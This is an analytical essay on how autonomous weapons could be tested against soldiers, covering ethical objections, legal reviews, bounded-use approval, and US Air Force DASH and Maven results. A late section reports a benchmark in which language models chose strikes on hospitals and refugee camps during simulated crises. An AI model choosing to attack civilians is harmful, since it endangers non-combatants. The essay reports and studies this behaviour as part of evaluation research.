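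In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser object that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. They thought most existing objections depended on the shortcomings of machines (Philosophical Disquisitions, *Should we stop killer robots*, 2015), and they wanted one that better technology could not remove. They compare the machine with a sociopathic soldier who follows every rule but is unmoved by the harm he does. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to war even if he never attacked a civilian, and Purves and colleagues think we should be equally uneasy about a machine that has no moral reasons.

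Purves and colleagues think this objection always counts against using the machine, but that other reasons can outweigh it, for example if the machine made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers. So a test result would matter a great deal to them, while it would make no difference to Asaro.

### Who answers for a false attack

After the shooting in 2009, Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. Human Rights Watch argues that in most cases nobody could say this about a false attack by an autonomous weapon. The machine cannot commit a crime, because it has no intentions. The commander did not order that attack and may have had no reason to expect it, and the same is usually true of the programmer. Victims who sued an American manufacturer would probably lose, because of the legal protection that Cummings wants to end.

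The ICRC disagrees with part of this, at least in principle. It insists that the people who launch the weapon remain accountable for the lawfulness of the attack. A test could help hold them accountable. If testers had approved a weapon only for open desert and a commander used it in a town, it would be clear that the commander was at fault.

Fault is less clear if the commander followed the rules. Suppose a weapon has a false-attack rate of 2% in its test, and the army uses it exactly as approved. If it encounters 1,000 civilian vehicles, it will probably attack about 20 of them, and nobody will have broken a rule. Soldiers also make honest mistakes that no court would punish, but a soldier can at least explain what he saw and why he fired, and his commander can take him off duty. With the machine, the nearest equivalent is to question the officials who decided that 2% was acceptable. Recording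 their names and reasons as part of the test would help, but it would not satisfy a critic who wants someone to answer for each death.

### The price of refusing

Suppose that on one part of a front, soldiers would kill ten civilians by mistake in a month and machines would kill four. An army that refused to use the machines out of respect for human dignity would accept six more civilian deaths, even though many of the people whose dignity it was protecting would be enemy fighters. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that any case for a ban must outweigh strong moral reasons of this kind.

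It is hard to say what would outweigh them. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a human or a machine kills a combatant. Two of the three had themselves proposed the objection about right reasons. Amanda Sharkey (2018), who opposes autonomous weapons, advises critics not to rely on dignity alone, because the concept is ambiguous and other weapons also offend against it.

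Sparrow replies that killing fewer civilians than usual is the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters cannot excuse himself by saying that others kill three. This is right about the soldier, but it does not show that ten dead civilians are better than four when those are the only choices. Sparrow also accepts that if the main aim is to reduce civilian deaths, a machine only has to be better than people.

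Defenders of the weapons can also appeal to the wishes of the people at risk. Sparrow discusses a claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred strikes by American drones, which had human pilots, to operations by the Pakistani army. He answers that people who must choose between two threats to their lives have not freely consented to either. That is a fair point about consent, but their preference is still some evidence of which threat was worse.

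A more promising reply is that armies could give soldiers better software instead. Asaro wants research money to go into helping people make better decisions. If assisted soldiers also killed only four civilians, no more civilians would die if an army refused the autonomous weapon. Testers could check this by including assisted soldiers as a third group, alongside the machine and the unassisted soldiers. That would still leave the harder case, in which the machine does better than the assisted soldiers.

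### People, tanks and crews

Many of these objections are stronger when the target is a person than when it is an object. The table shows how each objection applies to an attack on a tank, and whether a good test result could weaken that objection.

| Objection | Could a good result weaken it? | Does it apply to tanks? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines misread intent and conduct | Yes, for scenes like those in the test | Less, because tanks are military by nature |
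| Machines cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage | Only where there are agreed answers | Yes, if civilians may be nearby |
| The law requires human judgement | No | Yes, but people can judge more before launch |
| Nobody answers for errors | Only in part | Yes |
| Killing by machine is disrespectful | Not directly | Yes, if the tank has a crew |
| Machines cannot act for the right reasons | No, but it could outweigh it | Yes, if the tank has a crew |

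The ICRC would accept strict limits on place, time and the presence of civilians, instead of a ban, for attacks on objects that are military by nature. The kind of object matters because, in the ICRC's examples, a weapon that looks for the sonar signature and shape of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, while one that looks for utility trucks used by enemy soldiers may well attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Sparrow agrees that, within a limited area, machines may distinguish tanks, aircraft and warships very reliably, perhaps better than people. But a machine can still misjudge a tank, because some towns put old tanks in playgrounds, where children climb on them.

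Distinguishing between people and objects as targets fits the objection about context better than the one about dignity. The crew of a tank die when a machine destroys it, and Sparrow's argument about disrespect applies to them as much as to soldiers on foot. It does not apply to an incoming missile or an uncrewed drone, because nobody is inside. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people* (2023) uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for the treatment of people as data for a machine to sort. Campaigners who object to this therefore have reason to ask whether anyone is in the vehicle. *Targeting people* (2019), by the British disarmament group Article 36, supports a ban on targeting people but says that this alone would not address all the urgent concerns.

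Human Rights Watch doubts that armies would respect such limits. Defenders of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, used to argue that an army could lawfully drop them on an isolated target in an empty desert. Armies then used them widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Desert trials would be a poor guide to how an autonomous weapon performs in a town, but Human Rights Watch expects that armies would use it there anyway.

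## The case for approving one bounded use at a time

Many military testers and weapons lawyers would approve an autonomous weapon only for a bounded use, meaning a stated combination of target type, place, time and conditions. They would forbid other uses until somebody had tested them, and would never certify the weapon as a competent judge of targets in general.

American policy already leans towards approving bounded uses. The 2023 Department of Defense directive requires AI in weapons to have "explicit, well-defined uses", and testers must check it within those uses throughout its life. The department's 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems gives the practical reason. It is hard to generalise from particular tests because small changes in the input can change a model's output, some models are complex and opaque, and developers change the systems quickly. A perfect score against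 tanks on grass may therefore be poor evidence of how a system will perform against tanks in snow.

Limits also reduce the damage if a test result is wrong. CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) argues that autonomy "must be bounded" so that failures do not become catastrophes.

### How limits shrink the test

Suppose testers want to try a weapon against ten types of target, in five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, three levels of light and four densities of civilian traffic. That makes 2,400 combinations, which would require 120,000 trials at 50 each. If the army will use the weapon only against two types of target, in open desert, in two kinds of weather, at all three levels of light and away from civilian traffic, 12 combinations remain and the testers need 600 trials.

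Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that a legal judgement made before launch can become obsolete in fast-changing places or over long periods. A time limit helps reduce this risk. For example, if there is a 1% chance each minute that a civilian vehicle will enter an area, the chance that at least one will enter is about 10% in ten minutes and 45% in an hour.

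The Phalanx gun on warships shows how much it can help to limit where a weapon is used. The gun cannot tell a civilian from a fighter, or a friend from an enemy. Neither can an anti-personnel landmine, which many states have banned. In *Autonomous weapons systems*, Corn (2016) argues that the two are treated differently because of where they are used. Something that flies low and fast towards a warship is almost certainly a missile, whereas anybody might step on a mine. A weapon that attacked fighters on a city street would not have the Phalanx's advantage.

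| | Missile defence at sea | Attacks on fighters in a city street |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Fast, low objects flying at the ship | People, some without uniforms |
| Area | The air around one ship | Streets, doorways and rooms |
| Time in which facts can change | Seconds | Minutes or hours |
| Civilians | Rarely present | Nearly always present |
| What a test must cover | Detecting missiles and ignoring other aircraft | Civilians with tools or guns, surrender, wounds and proportionality |

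The directive reflects this difference. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, but a supervised weapon that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles does not. But approving a weapon for use "at sea" is too broad. The *Vincennes* shot down an airliner over the Persian Gulf, and a weapon on a ship under a busy air route needs a harder test than one on a ship in mid-ocean.

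Sometimes a limit can replace an ability. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, by the ethicist Nathan Wood, suggests that an army could use a weapon that cannot recognise wounded soldiers if it makes only a single strike, because it then has no chance to attack the people it has just wounded. (It might still hit someone whom another weapon had wounded earlier.)

### What a weapons review asks

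Lawyers already have a procedure that can produce a limited approval. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers can therefore accept some uses and rule out others. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but according to Corn it introduced its own reviews two years before the treaty.

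Damian Copeland, a colonel who works on international law for the Australian Defence Force, describes the traditional review in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). It has four steps:

1. Decide whether the item is a weapon, or a means or method of warfare, at all.
2. Check whether any rule specifically bans or restricts it.
3. Check it against the general bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects.
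4. Apply any stricter national policy.

Someone reviewing a rifle can stop after the fourth step, because the soldier who fires it will apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. An autonomous weapon does part of the soldier's job, so reviewers who stop there will not have examined the ability that critics doubt most.

Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that few states have a record of legal reviews, even for ordinary weapons, and that no standard method exists. They still regard reviews as a critical way to keep an autonomous weapon out of circumstances where it cannot predictably and reliably obey the law.

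### Copeland's functional review

In *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Copeland proposes adding a "functional review" of the targeting software. This review combines the older questions about the weapon itself with the targeting rules that apply because of its autonomous functions.

For a weapon that searches for mobile rocket launchers, reviewers would first identify the rules that govern the search, the standard of compliance the law requires and the places where the army plans to use the weapon. They would then collect performance data and assess the legal risk in each place. They would also decide how much control people need to keep and who is responsible, and note any behaviour they could not predict or explain.

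The reviewers would need tests in realistic scenarios, with varied terrain, weather and tactical situations. Copeland expects that a weapon may be able to perform a function lawfully in one situation but not in another. The launcher-hunter might pass its tests on open steppe but fail them beside a motorway full of long lorries. The army could then use it only on the steppe.

Copeland also wants reviews to start earlier and last longer, with lawyers advising the designers at the start, deciding on legality before the weapon goes to war, and monitoring it in service. The Australian military put the functional review into its internal guide and, as Copeland reported in March 2024, planned to try it out over the following 12 to 24 months.

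In his list, he tells reviewers to identify a standard of compliance but does not supply one. Two states could therefore give the same weapon the same trials and reach opposite verdicts.

### Corn's comparison with a new soldier

Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor and former army officer, bases his standard for autonomous weapons on the one applied to soldiers. He describes a soldier as an autonomous weapon system, because soldiers reason for themselves and no training can prepare them for everything. An army can never be certain that its soldiers will obey the law, but it may lawfully send them to fight because training and command make obedience likely enough. Corn calls this condition "compliance confidence".

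A soldier learns discipline in basic training, and then unit commanders continue the training, set an example and punish misconduct. A machine gets only the equivalent of basic training. Corn compares it to a replacement who goes into battle straight from basic training, although even that soldier would learn something from the leaders around him. The developers therefore have to do all of this work before the commander receives the machine.

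Corn therefore wants a detailed legal review, national standards that every autonomous weapon must meet, and a precise statement of the weapon's "task and purpose". That statement comes close to defining a bounded use. A weapon whose task is to suppress air defences needs a different test from one that attacks ground forces in a populated area. Armies set similar limits for people when they can. Corn notes that commanders try not to send a unit trained for high-intensity combat on a peacekeeping mission.

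Corn would require more confidence that the machine will follow the laws of war than he would require for a soldier, for two reasons. The first is that experts can find faults in software, while a soldier's faults may stay hidden until he does something terrible, as with Robert Bales, the American sergeant who massacred Afghan villagers in 2012. Cummings's later warning about testing machine learning suggests that Corn was too optimistic about finding software faults. His second reason holds up better. A commander cannot train or discipline the machine, so any fault it has at launch will still be there in battle.

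"More confidence" could mean that the machine must make fewer errors than soldiers, or that it may make as many but the army needs stronger evidence, such as more trials. Corn doesn't clearly choose between these meanings. He thinks a machine in close combat should not have to weigh proportionality better than a soldier, who has only a split second to do it. He also refers to the "best-trained soldier" in one passage and the new soldier in another, and a machine could easily outperform the new soldier but not the best-trained one.

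### Assessing each capability

Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, would divide the job further by assessing each capability, such as navigation or face recognition, together with its intended use. They argue that nobody can usefully regulate autonomous weapons as one class, because engineers can add autonomous functions to almost any weapon. Assessing capabilities separately would also avoid some disputes over definitions. According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, no one in Washington can yet agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

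Conn and colleagues propose two databases. A public one would list capabilities, their possible uses, the programming methods behind them and their known risks. Each weapon's developers would keep a fuller, mostly secret one, with the risks to watch for at every stage from design to deployment. If the intended use changed, they would have to update the entry.

Their example is face recognition. A weapon could use it to confirm someone's identity, to find a particular person in a public place, or to pick out everyone with some feature, such as glasses. A single error rate would not cover all three uses. Suppose the software wrongly matches one stranger in 1,000. If it checks one stranger at a door, the risk of a false match is 0.1%. If it scans 10,000 strangers in a market, it will probably produce about ten false matches.

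An error in one component can cause errors in others, so Conn and colleagues want testers to examine how the capabilities interact as well as testing each one separately. They propose no human benchmark or pass mark, so their databases would help testers decide what to examine but not how well the weapon must perform.

### One weapon, lawful and unlawful uses

Wood reaches a similar position on legal grounds. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* he argues that the duty of distinction applies to attacks rather than to weapons. A weapon that recognizes targets poorly has fewer lawful uses than a better one, but it may still have some. His main concern is whether the weapon is "predictable enough for a particular mission".

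Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries. The attacker has a bomb that would kill everyone in the building and an armed drone that would probably kill three to five of the civilians. The drone recognises uniforms well but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood assumes the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths, so the bomb would be lawful if it were the only option. But because the drone would do less harm, he concludes the attacker must normally use the drone.

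In this case the alternative to the drone is a bomb. The drone might fail a test that compared it only with soldiers, and the attacker would then drop the bomb. Soldiers might kill fewer civilians than either weapon, but at greater risk to themselves. So an army that approves a bounded use should also ask what it would do there without the drone.

Wood's view of the dead cleaners is less convincing. He counts them as incidental casualties, because the attacker aimed at the command centre and a drone, not being an agent, can't aim at anyone. But if an officer sent soldiers into the building with orders to shoot anyone holding a long object, few people would call the dead cleaners incidental. Whatever the correct legal label, testers should count each dead cleaner as a false attack, because they need that count to compare the drone with the bomb.

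Wars against fighters without uniforms are harder, and for these Wood suggests a limit based on behaviour. The weapon would treat each person as a civilian until it detected them aiming a weapon at friendly troops or legally protected people. This would simplify the test, since the machine would mainly have to recognise weapons and how people were using them. But the machine would miss lookouts and people planting bombs, so the army would accept more missed targets in return for fewer mistaken attacks.

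### When a weapon leaves its approved conditions

Approving a weapon for use in the desert doesn't protect people in a town if the army later sends it there, as Human Rights Watch expects armies to do. The Department of Defense directive partly addresses this problem. It requires designers to build the weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, and otherwise to stop or ask an operator. It also requires commanders to use the weapon in ways consistent with its testing and approval. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, which is when the temptation to stretch an approval is likely to be greatest. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an "inadequate response" to the legal and ethical risks of these weapons.

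Conditions can also change inside the approved area. A geographic limit may keep the weapon in an empty valley, but refugees can still walk in. Either people have to watch the valley, or the weapon has to recognise that the valley is no longer empty. If the army relies on the weapon to notice, the test should include trials in conditions just outside the approved use, where the right response is to stop.

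### Updates and learning

A software update that helps a weapon find tanks in snow might also make it more likely to attack snow-covered lorries. Retraining can change a model's answers in other scenes, so testers need to repeat more than the snow trials. Updates are also likely to be frequent. Before an American weapon enters service, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour.

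Testers can keep a standing set of trials and run all of them after every update. Much of this testing can be done in simulation, and the directive favours automated testing wherever feasible. Simulated results are only as good as the simulation, so some updates will still need field trials.

A weapon that learns during its missions is harder to deal with. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, explains that engineers usually train a neural network before using it, but a system based on reinforcement learning can keep adjusting itself by trial and error during use. Such a weapon would change slightly with each mission, and the original test would gradually lose its value.

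Hua still opposes a blanket rule that people must approve each attack or be able to override the weapon. A weapon that adapts to its surroundings might harm fewer civilians, and human control could make it perform worse. The lawyer Alan Schuller proposed that a weapon's compliance with the law must be reasonably predictable. Hua builds on this standard but would require the most predictable compliance that programmers can achieve.

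Either standard needs evidence, though, and tests of last month's version are weak evidence about today's. The simplest solution is to stop the weapon from learning during missions. It could record what it encountered, engineers could train a new version at base, and testers could treat that version as an update. The army would lose some of the adaptability that Hua values, but it would know that the version in use was the one it had tested.

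### What should trigger a retest

Under the 2023 directive, the amount of retesting depends on what has changed.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Any change after the first operational tests | Testers check that critical safety features still work |
| A new operating state, such as a new search mode | Testers study how the weapon behaves in that state |
| A change in how the weapon switches between states | Testers may have to repeat operational tests of the whole weapon |
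| A change in the surroundings that monitoring detects | Testers do more trials if the old ones no longer give enough confidence |
| Substantially different algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures | Senior officials review the weapon again, before development and before use |

The directive gives no number for "substantially", and an office in a hurry to deliver a weapon has a reason to call a change small. An army could decide in advance which results would require a full retest, such as a rise of more than one percentage point in the false-attack rate on the standing trials, or more false attacks in service than the weapon's test had predicted.

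The directive does not require a comparison between the machine and people, so it does not require retesting the soldiers when the conditions of use change. The soldiers' old results still hold if only the software changes, but to extend a daytime approval to the night, the army would need to test the soldiers at night too. Suppose the machine made false attacks in 3% of daytime trials and soldiers in 5%, and the machine's rate rises to 6% at night. The machine would look worse than the soldiers if the army used their daytime results, even though their rate at night might be 10%.

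## What comparisons of machines and people have shown so far

There are few published error rates for either machines or soldiers. The US Air Force has run the most detailed public comparisons, a series of experiments in which software and military crews planned attacks on the same targets. Other figures compare how well soldiers and software recognise objects, and a 2025 benchmark examined which targets language models choose. None of this work directly tests the ability to choose valid targets.

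### The first DASH experiments

The Air Force calls its series the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each sprint lasts about two weeks and takes place in Las Vegas. Companies write AI tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an air battle, and the battle managers try the tools in simulated combat.

In the first experiment, in April 2025, crews worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software, according to Executive Gov. The Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports. But a crew will probably be faster at the second of two similar scenarios whatever tools it uses. Having half the crews start with the new software would have removed the software's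 advantage of going second.

DASH-2 followed in July 2025. Its task was to choose the best available weapon to destroy a target that somebody had already identified. Six companies and one military team each built a tool. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind the experiments, said that an algorithm took roughly 8 seconds to produce 10 plans, while a human crew took 16 minutes to produce three. The algorithm was therefore about 400 times as fast per plan.

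Other participants gave different figures. Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, said that the machines were 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, an airman recalled that his crew needed about ten minutes without AI. The participants may have been timing different things, such as a tool working alone and a crew using one, but all agree that the software was much faster.

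Henley and Claude agree less about accuracy. In the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley describes the software as "on par with human performance". Claude said that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. A tired officer could easily miss such a subtle error.

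Both accounts could be true, because software can match people and still produce many bad plans if people also produce many bad plans. Henley gives no human score for DASH-2, so readers can't tell how high a standard "on par" was. The only validity figure is for one company's tool. About 70% of its recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that one correction to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. The higher figure is an estimate, and the company would need to test the corrected algorithm on new problems to confirm it.

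Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Thousands of variants on 20 problems are much weaker evidence than solutions to thousands of separate problems. If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, somebody would have to find the 1,800 that weren't. The tools ranked their solutions, which helps, but the most useful score would then be the share of top-ranked solutions that were valid.

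The companies had also spent two weeks adjusting their tools in similar simulations, often with battle managers beside them explaining what was wrong, so the tools might not score as well in a different kind of battle.

DASH-2 tested a step that comes after the choice of target, so a tool could get full marks and still recommend an effective weapon for destroying a refugee convoy, if somebody had entered the convoy as a target. Battle managers do consider the risk to civilians when they choose a weapon, along with the weather and dozens of other factors. Considering that risk is part of what Sharkey calls the easy problem of proportionality, and a future DASH could score it separately.

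### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

The third experiment, in September 2025, covered whole plans rather than single weapons. A plan for a bomber attack, for example, might set out the route, the refuelling and the suppression of enemy air defences. American, Canadian and British personnel typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". For the best AI tool the figure was 97%, and the AI systems could produce plans in under a minute, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

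Ohlund himself attached caveats to these numbers in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. They gave the crews an hour and kept them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified approximations of their usual data.

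People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables showing how likely each missile was to defeat a given target. People forgot parts of it. The company with the winning tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the text into a form its software could use.

Putting the crews under stress was reasonable, because real crews work under stress and Heller would want testers to measure them that way. But the machine should then face wartime conditions too, which means working from data nobody has cleaned up. Alternatively, the Air Force could have given the crews the cleaned-up tables in searchable form, which would have shown how much of the gap came from forgetting.

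The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% is for the people in general. Choosing the best tool after seeing the results favours the machines even if all the tools are equally good. Suppose seven tools each have an 80% chance of solving any problem, and each attempts 20 problems. The best of the seven will score about 91% on average, by luck alone. Choosing the best of seven equally good crews would also make that crew look better than it was.

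The Air Force could make a fairer comparison by comparing the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew. It could also choose the best tool on one set of problems and test it again on another. The last option is the most useful to a buyer, who wants only the best tool but needs to know how good it is apart from any luck that may have raised its first score.

Luck of this kind could hardly explain a gap of 49 percentage points, so the winning tool may well have been much better than these crews at this task, on this data. But a valid plan could still be unfinished. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. Human operators had to add the effects of weather by hand, because the simulation could not fully include them. Producing these plans is also only one of 13 steps towards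 a plan that a force could carry out, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in a larger experiment called MASH. The first recommended ways to deal with a target, the second matched weapons to it, and the third added the aircraft and other support the attack would need. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task. With the tools, the team finished five or six in that time, though by then it had also had a week's practice.

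The first of these tools may have come closest to identifying targets. Ohlund told reporters that the software analysed incoming information "to identify and categorize potential entities", which goes further than Henley's description. If it did, testers could have counted how often the software and the crews each labelled a civilian aircraft as hostile. The published results include no such count. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said data analysis was still under way, and the early trends he described concerned speed and the number of options.

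The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026 and compared crews with and without the companies' tools. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no accuracy figures for this round either. The rules of engagement did change while the crews were working, a feature that a test of target validity would need. If a commander suddenly forbade attacks on bridges, for example, a tester could count how many strikes on bridges each crew or tool still proposed ten minutes later.

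### Soldiers and Maven

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, comes closer to the question of what a target is. The name refers both to software that recognises objects in images and to the Maven Smart System, and people often confuse the two. The Maven Smart System is a platform, built mainly by Palantir, that puts the software's detections on a map with other intelligence and helps staff choose a weapon.

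In the best-known comparison, whose figures became public in 2024, analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time, and Maven about 60%. Much of Maven's training data came from deserts, and Maven did worse elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, mentions that the system had trouble with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

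These percentages do not separate missed targets from false alarms. If they are shares of real tanks recognised, the analysts missed 16% and Maven 40%, but the percentages don't show how often either mistook a lorry for a tank.

There is some information about Maven's false alarms, but no human score to compare it with. When the U.S. military first used the software in Somalia, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026). Yet during one live raid it detected somebody hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. *Maven Smart System*, an AI-written digest of *Economist* articles on The World This Wiki, reports about ten false detections per square kilometre in Ukraine. It also reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had a 30% success rate in the Philippines, where people walked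 against a background of jungle. The digest is a weak source, but if the Ukrainian figure is right, a weapon that relied on the software to search 50 square kilometres would have to reject about 500 false detections.

Recognition software has improved since then, so 60% is not a reliable figure for Maven's accuracy today, but newer figures are hard to find. Pierson (2026), who used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite images for the US government, writes in *Sensing the Threat* of models that outperform people at detection or classification, but does not say by how much. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence official, said in November 2026 that automated target recognition had "really earned its place". He talked about how fast the models learn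 and how much work they save, but gave no error rates.

Pierson also explains that an intelligence analyst can often stop at identifying a vehicle as a tank, but somebody choosing targets may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90. Even knowing the model may not be enough to tell whose tank it is, since Russia and Ukraine both use T-72s.

Another popular figure measures staffing. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a case study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes this as "artillery firing efficiency". The smaller group could match the larger one's efficiency and still hit more invalid targets, so the figure doesn't show how well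 either group chose them.

A strike in Syria shows why a test of detection may not measure whether targets are valid. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He said that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. A test of detection would have scored a hit for the software and a miss for the people, even if Barakat told the truth and the vehicle was not a valid target.

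Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia before and after the military deployed Maven there in December 2017. Civilian harm increased, and he found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This kind of comparison is valuable because it looks at what happened to real people. But it can't isolate the effect of the software, because the military keeps secret how many strikes used it. The Trump administration had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, which could by itself explain an increase.

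### Language models choosing targets

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) let language models choose their own targets, whereas in DASH the scenario supplied them. He tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in a simulated crisis between six invented countries, with the same model playing all six. Each simulation lasted 14 turns. In each turn, every country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

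Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes. Five were on military targets such as airbases, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. He counted the civilian and dual-use strikes and gave each of these targets a fixed number of expected civilian deaths, averaged from three real attacks of that kind. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths and one on a hospital as 210. He then calculated the average toll of a model's civilian and dual-use strikes, and the toll of its worst strike in each simulation.

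| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

With only 30 simulations per model, some of these differences could be due to chance. Only LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 differed by a statistically significant amount in the number of civilian strikes. The models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes, and the region had little effect on civilian strikes. All three models became more destructive as the crisis went on. The average number of expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

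LLaMA-3.1 made an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, about 1.4% of the 252 possible actions (six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns), but it made at least one such strike in two-thirds of its simulations. Neither figure is a false-attack rate, because calculating one requires counting the situations in which the right decision was to hold fire.

The models also did not have to recognise targets, because the list of actions named each one. A model that struck a refugee camp had chosen an action with "refugee camp" in its name. The benchmark therefore measured willingness to attack civilians, which better sensors would not change. For the dual-use strikes, it left out facts that decide whether an attack is lawful, such as whether enemy troops were about to cross the bridge. Drinkall concedes that a list in which half the actions are strikes may have encouraged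 aggression.

No people took part, and Drinkall suggests a comparison with human decisions as future work. Officers playing the same game might choose fewer civilian strikes, but Drinkall cites a hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted wargames lead players to escalate because the games hide the human suffering. A human benchmark from such a game could make soldiers look more ruthless than they are. Newer ones have since replaced all three models tested, so the scores are mainly useful as an example of the method.

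### What none of them measured

| Comparison | Did people take part? | What did participants have to do? | Did it measure false attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH and MASH | Yes | Mostly plan attacks on given targets | No |
| Maven in 2024 | Yes | Identify objects | No |
| *Red Lines and Grey Zones* | No | Choose actions from a list | Only strikes on targets labelled civilian |

None of these comparisons tested people and a machine on the same mix of valid and invalid targets and let both hold fire. An Australian experiment in which people had to shoot or hold fire comes closer. Without a test that meets both conditions, nobody can calculate a false-attack rate for both people and machines, and a missed-target rate can be calculated only under one interpretation of the Maven figures. The published scores also leave out the cases that worry critics most, such as a soldier who surrenders,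 a van that stops carrying troops, or a tank beside a full school.

The Air Force could fill part of this gap with the crews and simulators it already has. In its next DASH, it could add some airliners and ambulances to the list of identified targets without warning the crews or the companies, and count how often each planned to attack them.

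## What counts as the right answer

If the Air Force slipped an ambulance into a list of targets, nearly everyone would agree that a plan to attack it was an error. Many situations in war are less clear. Before testers can count errors in them, somebody has to write an answer key, the set of correct decisions against which they score both the machine and the people. The positions first differ over whether this is possible. Arkin, Lucas and others who would compare machines with soldiers assume that someone can write the key. Critics such as Noel Sharkey think nobody can do so for the hardest decisions, and if they are right, more trials won't help. People who would approve one bounded use at a time can avoid much of this dispute by choosing uses, such as missile defence at sea, where the right answer is seldom in doubt.

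### Facts, legal status and weighing

Suppose a lorry is standing beside a farmhouse. Testers who loaded it themselves know whether it contains rockets or flour, which is a question of fact. If it is full of enemy rockets, the rules on military objectives determine whether an army may attack it, which is a question of legal status. But if a family of five is asleep in the farmhouse, someone also has to weigh their probable deaths against the advantage of destroying the rockets, and two competent officers who agree on every fact may still disagree about that.

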